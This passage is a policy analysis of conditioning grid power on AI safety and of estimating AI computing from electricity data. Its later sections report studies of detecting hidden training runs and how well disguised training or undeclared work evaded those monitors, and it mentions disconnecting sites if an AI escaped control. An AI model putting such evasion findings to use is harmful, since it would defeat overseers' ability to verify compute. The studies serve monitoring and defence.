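| Detectable | Yes, because large clusters are hard to hide | Yes, but a utility may not know what the computers are doing |
| Excludable | Yes, because a seller can refuse | Partly, because a developer can generate its own |
| Quantifiable | Yes, by counting chips and their operations | Energy precisely, computing only roughly |
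| Concentrated supply | Very | Usually one utility per site, but thousands nationwide |

The biggest weakness of electricity as a point of control is that companies can generate their own. Many AI companies can buy gas turbines, engines or fuel cells, while few could make their own advanced chips.

Megawatts are also a less precise measure of computing than chips. A megawatt used by Vera Rubin GPUs does about three times as many 8-bit operations as one used by H100s, so a regulator who knew only a site's power could misjudge its computing by a factor of about three. A government can also reach most of the chip supply through a few companies, whereas it would need a national law to reach every utility. Sastry and colleagues put NVIDIA's share of the market for data center GPUs above 90%, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

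These criteria miss one advantage of electricity, which is that a utility supplies power continuously, while a chip seller loses most of its control once it ships the chip. A government that discovered a violation could therefore act against a data center already in operation. Sastry and colleagues discuss remote controls built into chips, which could do something similar, but they warn that some compute-based controls still need fundamental research.

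### Why a utility can't choose its customers

Under the duty to serve, which comes mostly from state law, a utility can make a customer wait for new lines or power plants, but it cannot turn away a paying customer because it disapproves of the customer's business.

Utilities also may not discriminate unduly between customers, which means they can treat customers differently only for reasons connected to the service. Suppose two 431 MW clusters apply to the same utility, one to train a language model and the other to forecast the weather. The utility can require the first to install batteries if it has larger power swings. But if both affect the grid in the same way, the utility can't refuse to serve the first on the grounds that its model might be dangerous.

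Regulators must also make sure that rates are "just and reasonable." In practice, a utility may recover its legitimate costs and earn a fair return but may not overcharge. FERC applies the same standard to the terms of service. A regulator who wanted to make AI safety one of those terms would have to show that the condition was related to supplying electricity.

### *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission*

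In the 1970s, the Supreme Court considered a similar attempt to use energy regulation for another purpose. In 1972 the NAACP and others asked the Federal Power Commission (FPC), FERC's predecessor, to require equal employment opportunity at the companies it regulated. The FPC said it had no authority to issue such a rule.

The U.S. Supreme Court agreed in *NAACP v. FPC* (1976). It accepted that ending discrimination was an important national goal and that Congress could give the FPC power to pursue it, but found that Congress had not done so. The NAACP relied on the words "public interest" in the laws that the FPC enforced. The Court held that those words were "not a broad license to promote the general public welfare" and took their meaning from the laws' main purpose, plentiful energy at reasonable prices.

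The Court did let the FPC consider discrimination where it raised costs. If a company owed back pay to workers it had illegally refused to hire, it paid twice for the same work, and the FPC should stop it from charging customers for the back pay. The discrimination's effect on costs had to be measurable, for example through a court judgment.

Energy regulators can pursue some other aims, but only those the law gives them. The Court listed conservation, the environment and competition as examples. Three years earlier, in *Gulf States Utilities v. FPC*, it had required the FPC to consider competition when a utility asked to issue securities. The Court also noted that the Federal Communications Commission could justify its rules on hiring because broadcasters had to serve the tastes and viewpoints of minority groups, but the FPC had no comparable duty.

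AI safety is even further from an energy regulator's job than the hiring rules were, because the NAACP wanted to change how utilities behaved, while an AI developer is only a utility's customer. Still, a regulator could consider AI risk where it created an energy cost. If Congress created an agency that could shut down unsafe data centers, a shutdown might leave other customers paying for an unused substation, so a state commission could reasonably demand more collateral from AI developers. It couldn't use the same reasoning to refuse power to a developer because its model might help someone build a weapon.

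### Could a regulator refuse without a new law?

FERC almost certainly could not refuse power on AI-safety grounds under current law. *NAACP v. FPC* limits its authority, and it does not control retail service. It also rejected PJM's curtailment plan, partly because the plan intruded on the states' authority.

State commissions have more control over data centers than federal regulators do, but their powers also come from statutes. *NAACP v. FPC* interpreted federal laws, so it does not bind state courts interpreting state law. Some state commissions also have broader duties than others. Even so, a commission that refused service to an AI company over AI safety concerns would have to explain why the duty to serve did not apply. It would probably lose in court unless state law clearly gave it the power to refuse.

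The best precedent for the other side comes from the natural gas shortages of the 1970s. According to the appeals court case *Arkansas Power & Light Company v. Federal Power Commission*, the pipeline company Arkla had a plan that ranked its customers for cuts, grouping industrial customers mainly by how they used the gas and whether they could switch to another fuel. In January 1973 the Federal Power Commission found the plan just and reasonable, with changes that left eight levels of priority.

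This shows that an energy regulator can sometimes consider what customers do with their energy. By analogy, a commission might give AI training low priority in a power shortage because a developer can pause it. But the commission would be judging who could best cope without power, and it would treat a safe model and a dangerous one alike.

A state legislature could go further by directing its utility commission to require proof of AI safety, just as Texas made curtailment a condition of service. The Trump administration would probably oppose this, as it has sought a single national approach to AI through the order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (December 2025). Congress could avoid that conflict by writing the condition into federal law.

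### President Biden's conditions on federal land

The federal government can set terms for the use of its own land without giving energy regulators new powers. President Biden tried this on January 14, 2025, with an order that appeared in the Federal Register as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025). It told the Defense and Energy Departments each to find at least three sites, if possible, that they could lease for frontier AI data centers. Companies would compete for the sites and accept conditions, including these:

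- Follow standards for physical security, cybersecurity and the protection of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model
- Sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, to cooperate on evaluating models developed or run at the site
- Report their investors, and limit the role of any that the government considered a security risk
- Buy enough new clean power to match the data center's use hour by hour
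- Pay all the costs of the project, including new transmission lines

In return, a company would get land and coordinated federal permitting, with a target of full operation by the end of 2027.

The order's safety condition was fairly weak. Companies had to cooperate with evaluations, but nothing in the order required them to give up the site or withhold a model if the results were bad. The clean power condition made the offer less attractive, because a developer could build on private land and burn gas instead, which would also have avoided the evaluations.

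President Trump revoked the order on July 23, 2025, after 190 days, with a new order published in the Federal Register, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) justified the change by criticizing the old order's "DEI and climate requirements." The new order still offers federal land, but it no longer requires AI model evaluations. It also adds financial support and faster environmental reviews for projects above 100 MW.

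Biden's order was in force too briefly to show much about whether companies would have accepted its terms. It does show how easily a new president can remove conditions that no law requires. A data center takes longer to build than the order lasted, so a developer would have had to guess which terms would still apply when the center opened.

### Faster power in return for security

The Institute for Progress, a Washington research group, argued in its series *Compute in America* that the government should help AI companies protect their models. It said that most companies lack the expertise to stop a skilled state attacker, and that those that spend heavily on security fall behind competitors that don't. The institute also wanted more electricity for data centers in the United States, because it thought Washington would have less oversight of the most powerful models if companies trained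 them abroad.

Those arguments support offering companies earlier access to power in exchange for meeting security standards. Companies could join voluntarily, and the earlier access could make up for the competitive disadvantage of meeting the standards. The government could offer this trade on federal land without a new energy law, but it would probably need a statute to move secure AI companies ahead of others on the public grid, because their security has no obvious connection to electricity service.

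How much security the government could get in return for electricity access depends on what that access is worth to the developer. Waiting a year for power can cost billions in lost revenue, but a developer that can build its own gas plant can avoid much of that loss. The government's offer would save such a developer only the extra cost of on-site power, or about $438 million a year per gigawatt if that power costs $50 more per megawatt-hour. The developer would therefore refuse security rules that cost much more than that.

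The offer would be worth more to a developer that couldn't get an air permit or turbines for on-site generation, which IFP itself recommended as the most viable way to build large clusters quickly. If policymakers make on-site generation easier for everyone, they will have less to offer in return for security.

### The 2026 moratorium bills

Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a much stronger condition on March 25, 2026. His *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passed certain laws and explicitly ended the moratorium. Those laws would have to require federal approval of AI products before release, share AI's economic gains with workers, and prevent data centers from raising electricity bills or harming the climate, among other things.

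The bill covers any data center used for AI "at scale." It also covers sites above 20 MW that can deliver at least 20 kW to a single server rack or that use liquid cooling. A Vera Rubin rack can draw 227 kW, more than 11 times that minimum, so the definition would easily cover new frontier sites. It would not cover many older business data centers, which use less power per rack and use air cooling.

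The moratorium applies to construction, so a developer couldn't avoid it by generating its own power. To discourage companies from moving abroad, the bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers in countries without comparable laws.

Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. House on June 24. The bill was still in committee in August, according to LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). After the November elections, Republican Senator Josh Hawley also called for a moratorium, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026).

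In February, Hawley had also cosponsored the GRID Act, which would require data centers to have their own power source so that households do not pay for them. That might protect households from higher bills, but it would move AI computing off the grid and make a condition on grid power less useful.

The Sanders bill comes closest of these proposals to linking computing directly to AI safety, but it is too broad. Even if Congress agreed on a way to approve AI models, construction would stay frozen until it also agreed on jobs, climate and the distribution of wealth. No AI company could earn an exemption through its own actions, so the moratorium would give companies no reason to make their models safer.

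### A condition on new connections

A narrower law could bar utilities from supplying power to a large AI data center until its operator had a certificate from an AI regulator. The regulator would check the site's security and test the developer's models. The utility would only confirm that the certificate was valid, so grid engineers wouldn't have to evaluate AI systems.

The certificate would have to cover whoever used the chips, which may not be the company that owns or runs the data center. Oracle runs the Abilene campus for OpenAI, for example, and Anthropic uses data centers that belong to xAI. Without this requirement, a company could connect a site with one tenant and later rent it to another that had never passed the tests.

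One objection is that such a rule would affect hospitals, banks and scientists who had nothing to do with frontier AI. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale AI and all non-AI computing from such controls. A regulator could identify much of this computing by checking power per rack, a measure used in the Sanders bill, and how the chips connect to each other. Cloud sites would still be difficult to classify because their customers can switch between AI and other work.

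Developers could also generate their own power. A rule that applied only to grid connections would encourage them to build gas plants, and the sites those plants powered would face no safety condition. Congress could close this gap by requiring the certificate before any large AI site started up, but the law would then be licensing data centers, and the utility would be one place to check the license.

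A developer could avoid a state's rule much more easily than a national one, because it can move training to another state but may need the US government's permission to take its chips abroad.

The rule would also favor companies that already had electricity, because it would exempt every connected site. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI could keep training at their current campuses, while a new competitor would have to pass the tests first. The exemption would also leave out the data centers most likely to produce the next powerful model. Congress could fix both problems by giving existing sites a deadline to qualify.

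### A cap on total AI power

A government that wanted to slow AI as a whole could limit the total power that AI data centers use. Regulators would set a national limit in gigawatts, divide it into allowances and require every AI data center to hold enough allowances to cover its peak demand. Sastry and colleagues list changing the overall pace of AI progress as a possible use of compute policy, though they disagree among themselves about which measures would be desirable.

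The cap would have to cover on-site generators, or developers would leave the grid. Sites that run both AI and other work would need a separate meter for the AI part, and companies would have a strong reason to describe AI work as something else. Overseas sites would have to be restricted by either a similar cap or tight limits on chip exports.

Even a perfectly enforced cap would treat a megawatt used to answer medical questions the same as one used to train a risky model. Companies might cut services for users first to protect their research. A regulator could exempt those services, but the exemption would be hard to police because the same chips can often both serve users and train models.

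Who benefited would depend on how the government handed out allowances. If it gave them away according to past use, the largest companies would receive a valuable asset for having built early. An auction would let newcomers bid and raise money for the public, but the companies with the most cash would probably still win. The government could cap each company's holdings, as long as it could also track who was renting from whom.

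### Emergency disconnection

A third law could let the government cut power to a particular site in an emergency, for instance if an AI system had escaped its operators' control or a company refused to stop a forbidden training run. Texas and the Southwest Power Pool already require certain large customers to have equipment that lets grid companies disconnect them, but the companies' authority to use it is for problems on the grid.

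Cutting the grid connection might not turn off the computers, because data centers can switch to their own generators, as many in PJM did during the July 2026 grid fault. An emergency order would have to cover on-site generators and batteries too, and officials might need people at the site to enforce it. They would also have to reduce the load gradually to protect the grid. At the Southwest Power Pool's limit of 20 MW a minute, a 1,240 MW campus would take about an hour to shut down.

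For most emergencies, ordering the company to stop its computers would be faster and safer than cutting the power. Cutting the power would be useful mainly as a backup if the company refused or had lost control. It could stop a training run, or an AI system that existed at only one site. It would do much less once copies had spread because, as Sastry and colleagues point out, running a single copy takes relatively little computing.

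An emergency power to disconnect data centers would treat old and new ones alike. It would give companies less reason to move than a cap would, since most would never face an order. It could still harm ordinary customers who share a site, so engineers would need a way to shut down one building at a time. A more serious risk is that a president could threaten to disconnect a company for political reasons, which would worry lenders. The law would need a narrow definition of an emergency, a short time limit and quick court review.

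### Better algorithms on the same power

All of these designs become weaker if developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave strong evidence that this is happening on December 4, 2026, when he reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That is less than a quarter of what EPRI estimated for xAI's Grok 3 in early 2025. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan credits algorithmic progress and considers training compute a poor guide to a model's abilities.

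A training run of 10²⁶ operations needs surprisingly little power. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. IFP reports that GPT-4's chips averaged about a third of their peak over a 95-day run, so the same assumptions give:

- Chips: 10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.33 × 8.2 million seconds) = about 37,000 H100s
- Power: 37,000 × 1.5 kW = about 55 MW

A 55 MW training run is barely above FERC's proposed 50 MW threshold for large loads. The same run could use less than 20 MW on Vera Rubin GPUs if the developer trained with 8-bit arithmetic. Amazon's New Carlisle campus has enough power for more than 20 of the 55 MW runs at once.

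*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters. Another user replied that the disclosure covers only "most" Claude models, so Anthropic's largest ones may have used more than 10²⁶ operations. That is a fair caution, but the problem remains even if they did. President Biden's 2023 AI order, which Trump revoked in 2025, required companies to notify the government of training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and most of the 2026 Claude models would have fallen below that threshold.

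To account for better algorithms, a regulator could keep lowering the size at which a data center needs a certificate. At 20 MW or less, however, the rule would cover many more ordinary data centers, making it harder to spare other computing.

A cap on total power has a different problem, because companies could keep getting more from the same number of megawatts. IFP estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. Chips do about 1.4 times as much work per watt each year. If AI power would otherwise grow by 65% a year, the combined growth is:

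| Scenario | Yearly growth in effective computing | Time to grow 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 1.65 × 1.4 × 3 = 6.9-fold | 29 months |
| Power frozen | 1.4 × 3 = 4.2-fold | 39 months |
| Power frozen, algorithms improve only 2-fold a year | 1.4 × 2 = 2.8-fold | 54 months |

Under these assumptions, even a complete freeze on new power would delay a 100-fold gain in effective computing (the amount of computing adjusted for better algorithms) by only about ten months. The calculation is generous to the companies because it assumes they replace all their chips with the latest models every year.

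The last row of the table matters because researchers need computing to find and test better algorithms. Kaplan still describes compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. If a cap slowed that research enough to reduce the yearly gain from threefold to twofold, the delay would grow to about two years.

Some algorithms help more in larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a method that saves 10% in a small run but makes a very large one four times as efficient. Companies that couldn't do larger runs would miss some of those gains. Davidson thinks this effect is probably small because companies seem to measure their progress every few months, before the size of their runs has changed much.

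One advantage of a power limit over some other proposed limits is that it would cover both pretraining and reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems. Both stages need electricity. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested pacing AI partly by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but their scores on the company's index of abilities rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. Kaplan warns that a limit on loss alone could push developers toward more reinforcement learning.

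Neither limit measures what a finished model can do. Anthropic proposes combining tests of a model's abilities, its capacity to evade monitoring and its role in developing new AI systems. A data center's certificate could depend on those tests, but the requirement would have to cover every site where the developer trains models, including sites too small to count as large loads.

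## Can electricity use show how much AI computing is being done?

A government that licensed or capped large AI data centers would have to find them and check how much computing they did. Electricity data could help with both, because every operation on a chip uses energy and utilities usually measure a site's use for billing. The data can reveal a large site and set a rough upper limit on how much computing it did, but determining what the computing was for takes much more than meter readings.

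### Who holds the evidence

| Evidence | Who has it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Connection requests and load studies | Utility and grid operator | Planned peak demand and opening date |
| Utility meter | Utility and customer | Energy use, typically every 15 minutes |
| Air permits | State or local agency, usually public | Number and size of on-site generators |
| Satellite images | Anyone who buys them | Buildings, substations and cooling equipment |
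| Thermal images | Governments and some private groups | Which equipment is giving off heat |
| Meters on servers or chips | Data center operator | Power use of individual machines |

A site that generates all its own power has no utility meter, so its owner may hold the only electricity records, although if the site burns piped gas, the pipeline company knows how much it delivered. Electricity readings from inside a data center are also hard to get. *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026) notes that public cloud providers restrict access to these readings because they can leak information about customers' work.

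Outsiders therefore rely heavily on images. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) had to estimate the power capacity of some sites from their floor area. Epoch AI counts the cooling units and measures their fans, but TechSpot reports that the resulting estimate can vary by a factor of two depending on fan speed. Permits and company documents help narrow the range. Even a perfect estimate would show only how much power a site could use, not its actual use, which a meter records.

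### From megawatts to operations

An inspector with a meter reading could estimate the computing as follows:

Operations = server power ÷ energy per operation × time × utilization

Energy per operation is what a chip would need at its theoretical top speed, and utilization is the share of that speed it reaches. Suppose a site full of NVIDIA H100s draws a steady 100 MW for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites tests in which an H100 server, which holds eight GPUs, peaked at 8.4 kW, below its rated 10.2 kW. The estimate then runs:

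- **All computing equipment:** 100 MW ÷ 1.2 for cooling and losses = 83 MW
- **Servers:** 83 MW ÷ 1.14 for networking and other equipment = 73 MW
- **Energy per operation:** 8,400 watts ÷ (8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second) = 1.05 × 10⁻¹² joules
- **Operations at top speed:** 73 million watts ÷ (1.05 × 10⁻¹² joules) × 7.8 million seconds = 5.4 × 10²⁶
- **Operations at one-third utilization:** 1.8 × 10²⁶

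The top-speed figure is the maximum for these chips when they work with 16-bit numbers. It is approximate because chips use less energy per operation at lower clock speeds. The last figure assumes the same utilization as GPT-4's training run and is a reasonable guess for training.

The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Chips and number format | Utilization | Cooling and losses | Operations in 90 days |
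|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | One-third | 20% | 1.8 × 10²⁶ |
| H100, 16-bit | One-third | 50% | 1.4 × 10²⁶ |
| H100, 16-bit | One-half | 20% | 2.7 × 10²⁶ |
| H100, 8-bit | One-third | 20% | 3.6 × 10²⁶ |
| Vera Rubin, 8-bit | One-third | 20% | 1.1 × 10²⁷ |
| Vera Rubin, 8-bit | Top speed | 20% | 3.2 × 10²⁷ |

The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest. Cooling matters least. Epoch AI estimates that cooling and other overhead add 20–50% to the electricity used for computing, a range that changes the result by only a fifth. Chip type matters far more. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a site in Nebraska had the computing capacity of 199,000 H100s in September 2026 and will have that of 904,000 by the third quarter of 2028. Its electrical power should rise by only two-thirds over the same period. An inspector would therefore learn more about a site's computing capacity from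 a list of its chips than from a more accurate electricity meter.

Utilization is harder to estimate, because it can be anywhere from below 1% to about 90%, according to Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) puts the power use of idle chips at 20–25%. A site can therefore draw many megawatts while doing almost no computing, so a power reading gives a useful upper limit on the amount of computing but no useful lower limit.

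Every row in the table is above 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order. A regulator could conclude that this site was large enough to reach that threshold, but not that anyone had trained a model there.

### Training, serving users or something else?

A site that draws a steady 100 MW for 90 days uses 216,000 megawatt-hours, whatever its computers are doing. Training a model and running a finished one for users, called inference, need comparable amounts of power. Training tends to hold thousands of chips near full power for days or months, while inference power rises and falls with users' requests. But many sites do both, and *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (2026) found that mixing them evens out a site's total power demand.

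The load may have nothing to do with AI. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that smelters, chip factories and paper mills also run around the clock. So do cryptocurrency mines. The U.S. Energy Information Administration has identified 137 of them, with a combined capacity of about 10.3 GW.

Faster meter readings reveal more, because the power use of a large training run rises and falls in a regular cycle of about a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector that looks for this cycle in a whole facility's power readings. In simulations, it caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1% of the recordings that contained no large run. The meter had to take at least two readings a second, far more than a billing meter takes.

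A 1% error rate would still mean about three false alarms a day at an honest site, so the researchers combined each day's results. That reduced false alarms to 3 in 2,000 simulated days. At that rate, a regulator watching 100 honest sites would get about one false alarm a week. When the simulated operator tried to disguise its training, the best disguise method escaped detection in 13% of day-long runs. In a test on a small model, that method needed 93% more computing to reach the same result. If the increase were the same for frontier models, disguising a run would nearly double the computing it needs.

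These results are promising, but Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real facility. Other loads with a regular cycle can also set off the detector, so an alarm would justify an inspection but would not prove a violation.

Researchers have tested sensors closer to the chip. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 and sampled the current 10 million times a second. They recorded 17 language models and 25 other workloads for five seconds at a time. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen before.

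The researchers then tried four ways of disguising training as inference, which slowed the training by 28–69%. They tested the classifier on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. It caught training at least 99% of the time for three of the disguises and 48–88% of the time for the fourth. Adding a rule that looks for a brief dip in power when the model updates its weights raised the rate for the fourth to at least 98%.

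In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) detected training without a probe, using nine readings that NVIDIA chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. Their accuracy was 98.2% over 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, but fell to 43–87% on the hardest disguised cases. The operator's own software reports these readings, however, so an inspector could trust them only if the chips had tamper-proof reporting.

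The 100 MW site would hold about 70,000 H100s, and fitting a probe to each would take a huge amount of work. A single facility meter would be much cheaper, but that method has the least evidence supporting it.

### Finding undeclared sites

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements and found that five include power monitoring, one use of which is to look for undeclared data centers. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), Wasil, Reed and colleagues say a government can monitor energy use without the other country's permission, for example with grid data from its intelligence agencies. They compare this to how economists check China's reported growth against its energy use. They warn that such coarse data may reveal only large violations.

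Whether electricity use can reveal a data center depends mainly on the data center's size. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably pick out data centers above about 10 MW, and power records become less useful below about that size. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide exceed 10 MW, which is few enough to check, but 10,000 to 30,000 exceed 0.1 MW. A 0.1 MW data center uses about as much power as a mid-size commercial building, and there are millions of those. Local utilities would also have to cooperate by giving access to their records.

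A limit of 10 MW may already be too high. By the estimate above, a 10 MW site with Vera Rubin GPUs could perform 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. Some proposals would cover much smaller sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) covers any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s would need about 24 kW, as much as 20 American homes, and no utility could identify such a small load from its billing records. The draft agreement would instead require the chips to be moved into monitored facilities.

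Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, include analysis of power grids and off-grid generation among their methods but also prefer to track chips. Following new chips from a handful of factories is easier than searching a country for the buildings that house them. Power data would serve mainly as a second check.

### Checking declared sites

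Power data is more useful once inspectors know where a site is and what it contains. Scher and Thiergart propose comparing the power a site draws with the power its declared chips should use, since a large gap could mean undeclared chips. This works poorly when a building contains both old and new chips, or both AI and other computers.

Baker and colleagues describe a fuller method, compute accounting. Meters on the equipment that powers each server would show how many hours the chips were active, and inspectors would compare that total with the hours the declared work should have taken. They would re-run parts of that work on trusted computers to confirm it was real. For example, 70,000 H100s running for 90 days provide about 150 million chip-hours. If the declared work accounts for 140 million, the other 10 million could have performed about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations at one-third utilization,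 well short of 10²⁶.

Inspectors could instead try to calculate the number of operations from energy use, but the researchers who designed the facility detector found that this gives only a weak limit. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), they measured energy per operation on NVIDIA A100s and found that it varied about 25-fold, mostly with the number format. They then created pairs of runs that used the same total energy. One run in each pair did only the declared work, while the other also did undeclared work equal to as much as 41% of the chip's full capacity. Their theoretical worst case was 116%, which can exceed 100% because the undeclared work can use a faster number format.

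The worst case falls to 5.9% if inspectors re-run the declared work, know the chip's clock speed and assume that any undeclared work is of a particular kind. Nobody can yet verify the clock speed without trusting the operator. The researchers tested single chips and do not extend their results to whole facilities. If the same shares applied to the 100 MW site, the operator could run 2.2 × 10²⁶ undeclared operations at 41%, more than twice Biden's threshold, or about 3 × 10²⁵ at 5.9%.

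Measuring electricity use works best for confirming that a site is shut down. Scher and Thiergart suggest verifying this from the site's power draw, as long as inspectors know about its backup generators. Chips can't compute without electricity, so inspectors don't need to know what type of chips the site has or how heavily they are used.

### What existing registries would add

Regulators already collect some of the information an AI inspector would need, though for other reasons. PJM's proposed Large Load Registry, the Southwest Power Pool's real-time reports and ERCOT's audit together cover where large sites are, how much power they use and who their customers are. Since 2024, the European Union has required data centers with at least 500 kW of computing equipment to report their energy use every year, a threshold low enough to include a cluster of a few hundred H100s.

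With access to these records, a government could list large sites and compare the list with satellite images and chip sales. A big load with no known owner or purpose would stand out. The records would be much less useful for estimating computing, because power regulators have little reason to ask which chips a site uses. If the records also included the chip model and the number installed, an inspector could remove much of the 20-fold uncertainty in the estimate. Grid operators typically receive readings every few seconds, which is fast enough to balance the grid but too slow for the training detector.

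Confidentiality rules would block much of this. Many states bar utilities from releasing a customer's usage data without the customer's consent or a legal order. The EU rule makes totals public but keeps the figures for individual sites confidential. In the United States, the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act lets federal agencies promise companies that their survey answers will be used only for statistical purposes. The government could use such a survey to measure national AI power demand, but not to enforce a limit against a company that answered it. An AI regulator would probably need a new law to get records that identify companies and act on them.

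Fast power readings can also expose trade secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that used physical signals from chips to recover the design and weights of AI models, and even users' text. A company would have good reason not to send such data to a regulator, and a country would have more reason to keep it from a rival. Baker and colleagues suggest copying the practice of nuclear inspectors, who examine a facility's instruments on site while the owner watches.
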